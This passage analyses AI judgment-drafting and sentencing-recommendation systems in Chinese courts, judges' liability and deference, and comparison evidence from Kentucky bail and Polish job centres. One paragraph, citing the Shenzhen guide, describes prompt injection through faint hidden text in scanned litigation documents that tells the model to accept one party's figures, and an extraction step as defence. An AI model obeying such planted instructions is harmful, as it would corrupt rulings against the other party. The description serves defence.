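By its own terms, the guide is for reference and guidance, so a losing party probably could not rely on it to overturn a judgment. Its authority comes mainly from the court that helped write it, which runs the best-known system of this kind. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) dates the guide's release to 21 April, although the published version 1.0 is dated May 2026.

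### Liu and Li on judges' first impressions

Liu and Li think the Shenzhen court may have been the first in the world to use a language model systematically to generate judicial opinions. They expect judges to keep deciding cases first, however much the technology improves, because judges, not machines, will remain accountable.

This pattern keeps the software from choosing for judges, but Liu and Li, drawing on behavioural research, argue that it may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. If the judge in the loan case leans only slightly towards 6% and enters that figure, she receives a page of orderly reasons for it and none for 12%. She may then feel surer of her view, although she has learned nothing new about the loan.

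A judge who writes the reasons herself may find that she can't convincingly explain why the text message had no effect, and look at the file again. A language model will usually produce a plausible explanation for whichever figure she enters, so if it drafts the reasons, she loses that test of her first impression.

Liu and Li tested the idea in an experiment with real judges and report "mixed evidence", so the danger they describe is plausible but not established. The University of Hong Kong's magazine, HKU Bulletin (2025), made the result sound firmer, reporting that one line of Liu's research has found that AI and large language models may reinforce judicial bias. The study also concerns the courts of one wealthy, technically advanced city, and its results may not apply to courts with weaker software.

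Liu, previously an outside observer of the Shenzhen system, evidently helped draft the 2026 guide. It names Meng Tianyi and Liu Zhuang as its drafters, and Liu's law faculty is one of the four institutions behind it. His involvement probably helps explain why the guide emphasizes the danger of over-delegation so heavily. The guide has less on the risk he and Li identified, that a judge who does decide first may become too confident afterwards.

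Editing may also be hard to detect from the judgment. *AI Penalty in Judicial Reasoning*, a 2026 article by John Zhuang Liu and Huijun Jia listed on Liu's HKU Law page, is subtitled "Indistinguishable from Human, Devalued When Revealed". If that holds for real judgments, a litigant could not tell from the prose how much the judge had written, and a court would have a reason not to disclose this.

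### Hainan, Xiangzhou and the SPC's own model

Hainan's high court uses software that extracts key facts and helps draft judgments. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, it uses natural language processing, deep learning and knowledge graphs (structured maps of how facts and legal concepts relate). Because the software draws on earlier rulings, it helps standardise sentencing and legal reasoning. It could therefore make an unusual judgment slower to write than a conventional one, even without a warning.

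The Xiangzhou district court in Zhuhai began using a drafting platform on 29 September 2024. Zheng Xi (2025), a law professor, reports that the platform's model was the first in China that a primary court had developed and trained. The platform answers legal questions, generates outlines and writes judgments. Its use in a district court suggests that courts well below the provincial level can obtain this technology, although Zheng Xi also argues that courts generally need help from companies to build AI.

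Some courts use language models for a narrower job. An AI assistant at Shanghai's No. 2 Intermediate Court analyses the earlier judgment, contracts and pleadings, tidies the hearing record, compares facts and summarises what the parties dispute. Judges can then write the reasons themselves, but if they do not return to the documents, an omission in the summary may still affect the judgment.

The SPC launched its Faxin language model in late 2024, according to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025). The Oxford institute describes a National Judicial AI Platform, apparently the same project, with 320 million pieces of legal information. The platform can compare many electronic files, extract outlines and generate text on request. In September 2025 it was still uncertain whether every court in the country would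 receive it.

According to the Oxford institute, Shenzhen's version 1.0 was built on the SPC's model, with the court's own additions. Shenzhen launched its system some months before the SPC launched Faxin, so it may have had early access or changed the underlying model later. If more courts build on one model, they will share its weaknesses, and agreement between two courts' drafts will be weaker evidence that the drafts are right.

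### The savings that courts report

The courts that run these systems are the source of nearly all the figures on their benefits.

| Court and period | What the court reports | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, from 2024 | Preparing a document takes under five minutes instead of an hour | Which documents, and whether checking is included |
| Shenzhen, July–September 2024 | 87,000 civil and commercial cases closed, up 31% | How many would have closed without the system |
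| Shenzhen, 2025 | 744 cases per judge, up 249 | How difficult the cases were |
| Hainan | Judgments in over 50% less time, writing time down 70%, procedural documents down by up to 90% | How the court measured the time, and how much judges edited |

The claimed five minutes probably covers only producing the text. If a judge needs another 25 minutes to check it against the file, the saving is half an hour. A court summons needs much less checking than a contested judgment, so the average time saved across both would be a poor estimate for either.

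Some of the Shenzhen figures are also hard to reconcile. Newsgd reports that civil and commercial judges closed an average of 49 cases a month in the summer of 2024, up from 33. The average rose by 48.5%, but the total number of cases rose by only 31%. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 590 judges in 2024 and about 670 the year before. If the totals and averages cover the same cases, part of the increase per judge came from a drop in the number of judges.

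The annual figures raise a similar problem, because the size of the increase depends on the baseline. An increase of 249 cases per judge, to 744, implies a 2024 figure of 495, so the increase was about half. Newsgd put the usual caseload at nearly 600, based on over 700,000 cases and 1,173 judges. From 600, the increase to 744 would be about a quarter. The two counts may well define judges or cases differently.

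Judges almost certainly work faster when drafting software saves them from typing parties' details into hundreds of similar judgments. But the courts compare one period with another, not judges who use the software with similar judges who don't, so changes in staffing or in the mix of cases could account for some of the gain.

Officials consider the results good enough to expand the programme. The SPC's president, Zhang Jun, spoke of "excellent results" in March 2026, when 23 courts in 11 provinces had adopted it, according to AsiaNews. The Shenzhen court said its system would go to dozens more cities. AsiaNews doubts that places without Shenzhen's technology companies will find the staff to make it work, and notes that there are no uniform national standards.

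### Errors and invented citations

Official accounts of the Shenzhen and Hainan systems give times and case numbers but no error rates. There also seems to be no public count of invented citations in Chinese judges' drafts. The risk of such errors is real in principle, but the available evidence is about the models and the documents fed into them.

*JurisBench*, a 2026 test of language models on Chinese civil litigation, comes closest to the work a drafting system does. Models complete four connected stages, starting with identifying the legal category of the claim and then the points in dispute. The test covered more than ten advanced models and found a significant gap between surface knowledge of law and the deeper reasoning that judging requires. The models had persistent trouble accurately understanding the statutory basis of a case.

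Each stage relies on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can carry through to the draft judgment. In the loan dispute, a system that treated the text message as irrelevant would leave it off the list of disputed points. The draft might then cite the correct statutes and reason well about every listed point, but still award the wrong interest. *JurisBench* did not test the Shenzhen system, which uses its own legal database and lets a judge intervene between stages, so its results do not give an error rate for that court.

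Parties can also introduce false law when they use AI to prepare their filings. In the LexisNexis survey summarised by Caixin Global's digest, 93% of lawyers and trainees in mainland China used AI tools. The Shenzhen guide warns that filings may contain AI-generated statutes and fictitious cases, and that an AI agent given such material will reason from a false premise. An agent with long-term memory could repeat the mistake in later cases.

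The guide calls for basing legal reasoning only on certified databases and having the software flag suspected false law in the filings. This check should catch a statute that doesn't exist, but it would be less useful when a filing cites a real statute that doesn't support its point, because the judge still has to read the provision.

A party might also try to manipulate the draft. The guide describes instructions hidden in images, audio or scanned documents that a person may miss but a model may act on. For example, a scanned receipt could contain faint text telling the model to accept the lender's figures. In principle, therefore, courts should not give an agent raw litigation documents until another process has extracted the relevant information. This reduces the risk of hidden instructions but makes the draft depend more on the extraction.

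In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court required lawyers to fully disclose their use of AI, and it later issued guidelines for litigants. Disclosure gives a judge a reason to check a filing more carefully, but it doesn't help catch mistakes that originate in the court's own software.

### Why a finished draft differs from a warning

A warning interrupts the judge and may bring in a manager, while a draft does neither. The judge can delete the draft without answering to anyone, but must then find the time to write a replacement.

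Suppose the loan judge receives a draft awarding 6% but thinks 12% is right. She must change the finding about the text message, rewrite the reasons, correct the total from 212,000 to 224,000 yuan and check that no sentence still assumes the lower rate. If she agrees with the draft, she can read it once and sign. Disagreeing therefore takes more work, even though nobody requires her to explain why she disagrees.

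Judges have less time to check drafts when caseloads are heavy. At 744 cases a year and about 250 working days, a Shenzhen judge finishes roughly three cases a day, including the hearings. Many of those cases are simple. But as faster drafting leads managers to expect each judge to close more cases, judges may not be able to use the time saved on writing for checking.

Which way a drafting assistant pushes a judge depends on its design. If she enters the outcome first, the ease of getting a draft favours her first impression, as Liu and Li fear. If the system predicts the outcome, it becomes easier for her to accept the software's figure. A model trained on earlier judgments will tend to produce a conventional figure, which would also make a later deviation warning less likely. The press reports of 2022 were about systems that predict the outcome, but the best evidence from Shenzhen describes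 one where the judge enters it first.

A court could design the screen to reduce either pressure. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue from the experience of American judges that an interface always influences how judges use generated text. In Shenzhen, the software could show the best argument for each rate before the judge chooses one, or link each finding to the page that supports it. Both would take longer than presenting a finished judgment, so courts would lose some of the time they bought the software to save.

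Drafting and supervision may also share one platform. According to the Shanghai high court's tender, the city's digital court began by alerting users to defects in cases, and its second phase adds help for judges in handling cases.

### Can a judge's edits be traced, and can a judge refuse the tool?

Shenzhen's guide requires the system to record the decision process as it happens and keep complete logs of what the agents do, including every tool they use. It does not expressly mention a log of the judge's edits. But if the court keeps both the generated draft and the final judgment, anyone with access to both can work out what the judge changed.

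The guide does not specify who may read these records, but it says that recording the process will encourage judges to decide prudently, which suggests that the records are not only for technical repairs. Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen court, told Xinhua that the system ensures traceability and "establishes clear accountability for supervision". Court managers are therefore likely readers, although neither statement shows that they routinely compare drafts with judgments.

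Such a comparison could push judges to edit drafts either less or more. A manager who wanted speed might ask why a judge rewrote most drafts, while one worried about automation bias might question a judge who signed 200 drafts without changing a word. The guide's emphasis on careful review better supports the second use, but a court under pressure to close cases might prefer the first.

The Shenzhen guide requires respect for judges' power to decide, but it does not repeat the right in the 2022 Opinions to decline AI assistance. By late 2024 the courts had used the system in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases. That figure suggests that a judge would have found it hard to avoid the system altogether. It doesn't show that 95% of judgments began as machine drafts, because a case would presumably count even if a clerk had used the system only at filing.

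Refusing an individual function is easier, and judges elsewhere have done it. Zheng Xi reports from conversations with lower-court judges that many complained of systems so unintelligent and unpleasant to use that judges were unwilling to use them or refused. These complaints concern court software in general, much of which was probably older and clumsier than Shenzhen's. As drafts improve, fewer judges will have that reason to refuse, and those who still prefer to write their own judgments will have to keep up with colleagues who rely on the drafts.

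## Who answers for a judgment, and who can see what the system recommended?

Article 5 of the 2022 Opinions keeps judges responsible for their decisions even when AI helped, but it doesn't specify when a wrong decision can end a judge's career. Older rules on judges' liability specify this, but they don't mention AI.

### When is a judge liable for a wrong decision?

The Supreme People's Court's 2015 Opinions on the judicial responsibility system make judges answerable for life for the quality of the cases they decide. But judges are liable for unlawful adjudication only if they intentionally break the law in a case, or if their gross negligence leads to a wrong judgment and serious consequences.

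The 2015 Opinions give examples of intent and gross negligence rather than defining them. Most of the examples involve plain misconduct, such as taking bribes, inventing cases or destroying evidence. Two others could easily arise from careless use of software: leaving out important evidence when reporting a case to the panel or the adjudication committee, and making an error in the operative part of the judgment, which orders someone to pay or go to prison. In both situations, gross negligence is enough to hold the judge responsible if serious consequences follow.

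Suppose a judge reports a fraud case to her panel from an AI summary that omits a receipt, and the panel convicts an innocent man. Her liability would depend on whether relying on the summary without opening the file was grossly negligent or merely careless. The rules set no standard for how much of a machine's output a judge must check. Zhou (2016), in *On Judge Accountability under the Reform of Judicial Responsibility System*, criticized the 2015 Opinions for leaving the standard of accountability unclear and called for a statute on disciplining judges. The Supreme People's Court's 2021 rules on disciplinary procedure did not clarify that standard, because they refer decision-makers back to the Opinions.

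A judge is not liable just because a retrial changes the outcome of her case. The court cannot hold her responsible for a "wrongful case" if the cause was new evidence or a change in law or policy. She is also protected if the cause was a disagreement about what a provision means and she can reasonably explain her reading as a professional one. The same applies to disputed facts if she can explain her view under the rules of evidence.

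Under the 2021 rules, a court investigates its own judges. If a breach may deserve punishment, the court asks a disciplinary committee for an opinion. The committee sits at provincial level or, for SPC judges, at the SPC, and at least half its members are judges. It decides by a two-thirds majority whether the judge committed a breach intentionally, through gross negligence or through ordinary negligence, or committed no breach. The judge can read the case materials, present evidence and object to the finding. The court then decides on the sanction, from delayed promotion to removal, and records it in the judge's personnel file. The SPC set up its own committee only in January 2025, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court Developments, December 2024-January 2025* (2025).

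For minor breaches, a court may also formally admonish a judge or order a self-criticism without the case reaching a committee. Ding Lianghua, a law professor, argues in *The Layers of Judges' Liability* that although the disciplinary procedure covers only intent and gross negligence, judges remain responsible for other unlawful judging.

It is hard to tell how often a wrong judgment leads to punishment. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu and Finder, 2026) reports that courts investigated and disciplined 995 local court staff and nine SPC staff. These figures do not separate wrong judgments from bribery, or judges from other staff. Courts also revised 3,992 judgments after challenges by prosecutors, so most revisions probably did not lead to discipline.

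### Did recent reforms change how courts appraise judges?

Appraisal affects many more judges than discipline does. Under the 2015 Opinions, each court keeps a performance file on its judges that covers their number of cases, trial quality, skills, integrity and outside evaluations. The file is an important basis for appointments, awards and promotion. The protection for reasonable mistakes applies to liability for wrongful cases, but the article on appraisal has no matching exception. A reversal that could not justify discipline might therefore still count against a judge when promotions are decided.

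The SPC has changed how it evaluates courts and judges several times. According to China Justice Observer, a 2008 system for assessing courts, revised in 2011, had 31 indicators of fairness, efficiency and effect. The SPC later cancelled court rankings and turned most targets into reference data, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court overhauls judicial performance indicators*. But in November 2021 it issued new guidance on evaluating judges, with different indicators for each level of court, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Improves Performance Evaluation of Judges*. A national set of trial-quality indicators followed in 2023.

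In November 2024, Liu Shuo (2024) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the Supreme People's Procuratorate had gone further and stopped using its evaluation indicators and ranking local offices by their figures. The procuratorate said improper appraisal had led some prosecutors to pursue good-looking numbers instead of good casework. The decision did not cover the courts, and in October 2025 the SPC held a meeting to analyse nine months of trial data (Supreme People's Court, *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters*, 2025).

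The SPC still treated appeal rates as a sign of quality in February 2026. *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件* (Feng Jiashun, 2026), another Xinhua report, gives an appeal rate of 2.88% in first-instance civil and commercial cases and a retrial application rate of 0.46%. It presents the sharp fall in both as evidence that trial quality and efficiency were improving. The courts therefore seem to have kept their indicators, although national rates do not show how any one court scores its judges.

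Fan (2024), in *The Jurist*, explains that a court's targets reach individual cases through supervision by court leaders, who divide the targets among judges and tie trial results to personnel decisions. Leaders' review of judgments, which the SPC promotes again in its 2026 work report, continues this approach. A division head who needs fewer appeals has reason to prefer outcomes that the parties expect, and a judge can often find those outcomes by looking at how other courts ruled.

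An unusual judgment may not seem right until years later. Caixin's *Why China’s Judicial System Is Reforming Its Rigid Evaluation Criteria* (2025) reports that in December 2020 Wan Xuancai, a court president in Guangdong, acquitted a drunk motorcyclist who had posed little danger and shown real remorse. Such verdicts were rare, but many people praised this one in 2024, after national guidelines had allowed more leniency in some drunk-driving cases. An appraisal at the end of 2020 could not have taken those guidelines into account. Wan's position probably also helped, since an ordinary judge would have had to worry about what the court president thought.

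### Two judges who both turn out to be wrong

In this invented example, two judges in different courts each try a fraud case alone, and the software recommends three years in prison in both. The first judge follows the recommendation. A retrial court later cuts the sentence to 18 months because the software missed evidence in the file that the defendant had repaid his victims. The second judge gives her defendant 18 months because she believes his repayment receipts. The receipts turn out to be forged, and a retrial court raises the sentence to three years.

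Neither judge broke the law on purpose, so each is liable only for gross negligence with serious consequences. On paper, the second judge has the better defence. She weighed the receipts and can explain why she believed them, and the proof of forgery may count as new evidence. The first judge has to explain why he overlooked evidence in his own file. The recommendation doesn't help him, because an investigator can't tell from it how he assessed the repayment.

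In practice, the second judge may find it harder to defend herself. The first can point out that most judges gave about three years in similar cases, so his sentence looks reasonable even if his reasoning was poor. The second may have received a deviation warning before she signed, and an investigator could treat it as notice that something was wrong. If her court made her justify the draft to its leaders, as Luo reports some courts do, her written reasons could help protect her. The first judge would have had no warning to answer, and there may be no record that he considered the repayment.

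The 2015 Opinions and the 2021 rules do not settle whether a warning counts as notice or whether relying on a recommendation reduces a judge's fault. They also leave open whether the materials a judge may read before a disciplinary hearing include the software's logs. Without the logs, the first judge could not show what the system had displayed to him.

Under the 2015 Opinions, a leader who neglects supervision, intentionally or through gross negligence, may also be responsible if a wrong judgment with serious consequences results. A division head who ignored an alert on the second judge's draft would have to explain why, while the first judge's draft would have produced no alert. A cautious division head therefore has a reason to question the judge who departs from the system's recommendation, even though the rules on judges' own liability treat the two judges alike.

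A judge who defers to software is also worse off than one who defers to the adjudication committee. If the committee overrules a panel and gets the case wrong, the committee members in the majority are responsible and the panel is not, provided it reported the case honestly. A human assistant who makes a mistake also shares responsibility. The 2015 Opinions have no such provision for software or its developer, so a judge who accepts a bad recommendation against her own judgment remains fully responsible for the result.

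### What can the parties see?

Most records of how a judge reached a decision stay inside the court.

| Record | Who receives it | What the parties can see |
|---|---|---|
| Trial report, including any account of the case search | The panel and others in the court who discuss the case | Nothing |
| Response to a guiding case that a party cited | The parties | The reasons in the judgment |
| AI recommendation | The judge, and possibly managers | The 2022 Opinions require no disclosure |
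| Deviation warning | The judge, managers or both | The 2022 Opinions require no disclosure |
| Judge's explanation of a departure | Court leaders or colleagues | Only what the judge repeats in the judgment or at the hearing |

Parties and their lawyers cannot see trial reports, so, as Supreme People's Court Monitor points out, a party can check the accuracy of a judge's search only through the court's response to the cases the party cites. Citing cases gives lawyers a limited but useful way to contest a recommendation they have not seen. In the first fraud case, the defence could have cited a listed case in which repayment halved the sentence, and the judge would have had to answer it in the judgment. Lawyers also have more judgments to search, since courts put almost 11 million online in 2025, 13.3% more than the year before, according to Zhu and Finder.

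On appeal, a party can argue that three years was too long without knowing that software proposed it. Arguing that the judge deferred to the software is much harder, because the party would have to prove that the judge saw the recommendation and let it decide the outcome, and the court holds the records. Article 5's ban on AI replacing the judge is only SPC policy, so China's procedure laws, which reserve judicial power to the courts, offer a firmer ground of appeal. Even then, the appeal court could accept that the judge read the recommendation, agreed with it and made the decision herself.

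A defendant would probably benefit most from seeing a warning if the judge changed the draft after receiving it. If a judge planned a sentence of 18 months, received a warning and then signed a judgment for three years, the defendant would have good reason to ask what changed her mind, but he would see only the final sentence and its reasons. It is unclear whether any Chinese appeal court has ordered the record of such a warning to be disclosed.

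Zheng Xi considers this a problem for the defendant's right to challenge evidence. To use that right, a defendant needs to know what he is challenging and to have an opponent in court who can answer him. He has neither if the recommendation's algorithm and data are secret and its developer is absent. A court might reply that the recommendation isn't evidence and that the judge must decide from the file, but that answer is fair only if the judge did so, which the defendant cannot check.

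### Zheng Xi on the companies behind the software

Zheng traces much of the problem to the companies that build court software. They have good commercial reasons to take part. iFlytek, for example, earned 728 million yuan in 2023 from work for courts, police and related bodies. Officially, the companies develop, maintain and operate the software, but Zheng argues that they have taken on three further roles.

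Companies process the courts' data. One Beijing company built more than 5,000 digital courtrooms and handles over 20,000 hours of trial recordings a day. Court data can include fingerprints, DNA and a panel's secret deliberations, so a leak by one employee could do great damage.

Companies also gain some control over procedure when their tools assign cases, separate simple cases from complex ones or monitor how long trials take. In Hefei, a district court and iFlytek jointly set up a centre with its own staff to handle electronic service of documents, scheduling and transcription. Most of this work is clerical, but a program that assigns a case to a simplified procedure also affects how much attention the case gets.

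Zheng's most serious claim is that companies take part in judging. He argues that even an optional recommendation looks scientific, which puts heavy pressure on a judge who decides otherwise, especially if a deviation triggers an alert to court leaders. He expects some judges to adopt recommendations to escape that pressure and responsibility for the judgment, though under the 2015 Opinions they would still be responsible. His evidence for the pressure comes mostly from other scholars' work and published accounts of court systems. It includes no measurements of how often judges give way, so it is better evidence that this could happen than that it generally does.

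His remedy is "limited participation". Companies would build and repair the tools and respond to security failures. The tools would offer only reminders, suggestions and reference material. Companies would not help create legal rules through judgments or decide the most important questions, such as guilt in a criminal trial or the legality of an official act. They would not handle the state's most sensitive data, and would have to seal or delete other data after using it. A judge with a technical problem would go through the court's technology department instead of contacting the company directly.

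These limits would prevent some obvious conflicts of interest, but Zheng's examples of questions reserved for the judge do not include the length of a sentence, which the best-known Chinese prediction tools calculate. A company could stay out of the decision on guilt and still greatly influence whether a thief served one year or three.

Zheng would also require companies to disclose technology that has a major effect on fairness or on a citizen's core rights. To protect trade secrets, a company could do so under a confidentiality agreement with the court and the person affected. A defendant could then test the basis of a recommendation, though he would still need a way to find out that the court had received one. People whose rights a company had harmed could file complaints under the Criminal Procedure Law or, for misuse of data, with a regulator.

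Zheng would hold companies liable for breaking the law or for negligence that caused a data leak, but is more lenient about wrong recommendations because AI development has to tolerate some errors. If a technical standard set a realistic error rate, a company could rely on it to avoid liability. A judge who accepted a wrong recommendation within that rate would have no equivalent defence under the 2015 Opinions and would remain answerable for the judgment for life.

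## Does having to explain disagreement make people defer to a recommendation?

In theory, having to explain only disagreement can be enough to make a judge sign a sentence she thinks is probably wrong. The strongest practical evidence comes from a trial with American doctors, who prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics when they had to write a justification for each prescription. But a recommendation also changed bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could override it with a few spoken words. In Polish job centres, clerks rarely overrode a computer, mostly because they lacked time and partly because they feared their supervisors. The evidence on Chinese judges is mostly opinion.

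### What an explanation costs

Suppose software recommends three years in prison for a fraud, and the judge thinks there is a probability *p* that this is wrong. To keep things simple, the only alternative is 18 months, and one of the two sentences is right. A right outcome is worth *b* more to the judge than a wrong one. If she overrides a wrong recommendation, she is therefore better off by *b* than if she had followed it. If she overrides a right one, she is worse off by *b*. Either way she pays *c* to explain herself, which might mean an hour of writing or an awkward talk with the division head. Her expected gain from overriding is:

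*pb* − (1 − *p*)*b* − *c* = (2*p* − 1)*b* − *c*

Overriding pays when (2*p* − 1)*b* exceeds *c*, that is, when *p* exceeds 1/2 + *c*/(2*b*).

With no explanation to write, the judge overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If she has to write one, and *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, she overrides only when she is more than 70% sure it is wrong. At 60%, overriding would gain her 2 on average, which is less than the 4 she would lose by writing the explanation, so she signs the recommended three-year sentence.

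If agreeing required an equally burdensome explanation, the threshold would return to 50%, because only the difference between the two burdens affects her choice.

| Value of being right (*b*) | Cost of explaining an override | Cost of explaining agreement | How sure she must be to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 70% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 65% |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 90% |
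| 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The last two rows show why the duty to explain could matter most in small cases. A form takes about as long to fill in for a bicycle theft as for a murder, but the judge probably has less at stake in the theft. When *b* falls to 4, she can at best break even by overriding the recommendation, even if she is certain that it is wrong.

In the same model, suppose a judge hears 100 cases and her doubts about the recommendations are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. She would override 50 recommendations without the duty to explain and 30 with it. In the 20 cases where the duty changes her decision, her doubt averages 60%. If her doubts are accurate, 12 of those recommendations are wrong and 8 are right, so accepting all 20 leads to four more errors than overriding them. But if she is overconfident and only 6 of the 20 are wrong, accepting them leads to eight fewer errors. More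 deference is therefore bad for defendants only if judges are good at recognising faulty recommendations.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the judge's doubt is fixed, but having to write reasons may change it. A judge who tries to justify 18 months might look again at the repayment receipts and notice that the dates don't match. She might also find a stronger reason for leniency than the one she started with.

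The best argument for requiring reasons is that they can also expose a bad override to someone else. An honest judge with good evidence can explain herself quickly, while a judge who has taken a bribe has to invent an explanation that a colleague might check. If the burden of explaining is 2 for a well-founded override and 8 for a baseless one, the thresholds with *b* at 10 are 60% and 90%, so the duty discourages bad overrides much more than good ones.

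That argument depends on who reads the explanation. If a division head objects to every departure from the recommendation, a judge who explains one well will have nearly as much trouble as a judge who explains it badly. The duty also wouldn't expose a bad agreement, since a judge bribed to give the recommended sentence would have nothing to explain. Requiring reasons for agreement as well would formally cover such cases, but judges with heavy caseloads might paste in the same two sentences each time.

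Finally, the model assumes that a mistake hurts the judge equally whether she overrode the recommendation or followed it, but evidence from Kentucky makes that doubtful.

### Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. By 2011 the tool was a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A court officer interviewed each arrested person, filled in the checklist and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then described the case and the risk level to a judge, usually by phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

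On 8 June 2011 a Kentucky law added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge who wanted money bail anyway had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk". This duty to explain was very light and applied only to judges who departed from the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that, under the law, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by only 4 points. This is evidence against the view that a duty to give reasons produces near-automatic agreement.

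The recommendation did influence judges, though. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Judges received the same risk levels throughout, so better predictions could not explain a change in their decisions in June 2011. The paper compared the trend in low- and moderate-risk cases with that in high-risk cases, which never carried a recommendation. Decisions to release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points.

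Albright also compared cases just below and just above the boundary at 14 points. Those defendants were nearly alike in risk, but only the ones below the boundary received the recommendation. Other things also differed at the boundary, so Albright subtracted the gap from before the law. For these borderline cases, lenient decisions increased by about 50%. The period before the law covered only less than three months because Kentucky had changed its scoring method in March 2011. Albright found similar results with several methods and conservative adjustments, which makes a fluke less likely.

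The 4-point and 10-to-15-point figures measure different things. Some defendants who are given money bail pay it and are released. Letting them go without bail counts as a more lenient decision, but it doesn't increase the number of people released.

Judges still often rejected the recommendation. Before the law, 32% of all defendants got bail without a money condition. The rate in low- and moderate-risk cases then rose by 15 to 20 points, unadjusted for other trends, which suggests that judges overrode roughly half of the recommendations they received. The legislature had set an ambitious cutoff that recommended release in 90% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, it would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

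### Blame as part of the cost

Saying a few words on the phone takes almost no effort. If *c* were 0.2 and *b* were 10, the threshold for an override would rise only to 51%, so the effort of explaining can hardly account for a 50% increase in lenient decisions.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges' reputations. In her model, judges risk blame for needless detention if they demand money bail, and for rearrests or missed court dates if they don't. Suppose detention brings a judge 2 units of blame and money bail leads to detention half the time, so she expects 1 unit from demanding it. If misconduct after a lenient decision brings 10 units, she demands money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. When the legislature recommends leniency, she can share the blame with it. If that halves her blame for misconduct to 5 units, she demands money only when the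 chance is above 20%. She would now release a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, even though her assessment of him hasn't changed.

Albright argues that visible mistakes harm judges less when they followed the recommendation, and expects judges who depart from it to receive more blame. Her supporting examples are anecdotes. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people. After a defendant killed six people, the Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal over the man's low bail, which was inconsistent with his risk assessment.

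The earlier model can also include blame, as an extra penalty *k* for a wrong override that the judge would escape if she made the same mistake by following the recommendation. She then overrides when *p* exceeds (*b* + *k* + *c*)/(2*b* + *k*). If *b* is 10 and *k* is 5, she must be 60% sure when she has nothing to explain, and 76% sure when explaining adds a burden *c* of 4. Requiring the same explanation for agreement would only bring the threshold back to 60%, because following would still be safer for her. China's rules on judges' liability and supervision might create this difference in blame even in a court that never asked for reasons.

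Albright's study doesn't prove that blame was the mechanism. The same law introduced the recommendation and the duty to give a reason on the same day, so comparing decisions before and after it can't separate their effects. A judge can say "flight risk" in a second, but saying it to a court officer might still make her feel that she has put herself on record. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) gives some support to the idea that judges use scores to protect themselves. It examines how judges in American criminal courts use them to manage their own legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political pressures.

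Judges also differ greatly in how much they defer. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendations often gave criminal history or the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did. These departures look more like considered disagreement about what matters than carelessness.

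In Kentucky, the lenient recommendation widened a gap between Black and white defendants, even though the recommendation and the duty to explain departures from it were uniform. Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that these judges may have felt it gave them less political cover.

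### Poland's job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. The software used 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and time out of work. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, it put about two-thirds of people in the middle group, which received most of the resources. It put about 30% in the group with the most serious difficulties, for whom local centres did little in practice.

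The result was meant as advice, and the clerk could accept or reject it on screen. Early statistics indicate that clerks rejected just under one result in 100. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, explains that staff mostly lacked the time to consider each result in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. AlgorithmWatch does not mention a duty to give reasons. Workload and management alone can therefore make an optional recommendation nearly final, or at least the clerks' deference can't be assumed to come from a duty to explain.

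Trust in the software is a poor explanation for the low figure. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. An office can find a tool useless without thinking each result is wrong, but a clerk who trusted the profiles would be unlikely to call them useless.

The clerks also had little to gain by catching a mistake. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argue that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. In the model, this lowers *b*, because a clerk loses very little by accepting a wrong profile if nobody can overturn it, and even a few minutes of checking may not be worth the time.

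Centres used the system differently, which the average doesn't show. In many centres the computer effectively decided, while in others staff used its result as one part of a wider assessment. Some adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people for its report on the system. These sources show what clerks did and what they said about it, but they can't show how many more results clerks would have changed with more time or kinder supervisors, because no comparable group of centres had either.

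After criticism from auditors and a ruling by Poland's Constitutional Court in 2018, the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019. The court objected that parliament should have set the scope of the data in a statute, and the rarity of overrides was not the reason the system ended.

### Doctors and unnecessary antibiotics

Medicine offers a cleaner test, because researchers can assign the duty to explain at random. Antibiotics don't help with colds, flu and most other viral infections, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. The researchers behind *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a trial called BEARI, thought that many doctors already knew the guidelines and that more education would therefore do little. They tested three ways of changing behaviour:

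- a prompt asking the doctor to write a justification for prescribing an antibiotic;
- an order screen that suggested treatments other than antibiotics;
- emails comparing the doctor's prescribing rate with those of the best performers.

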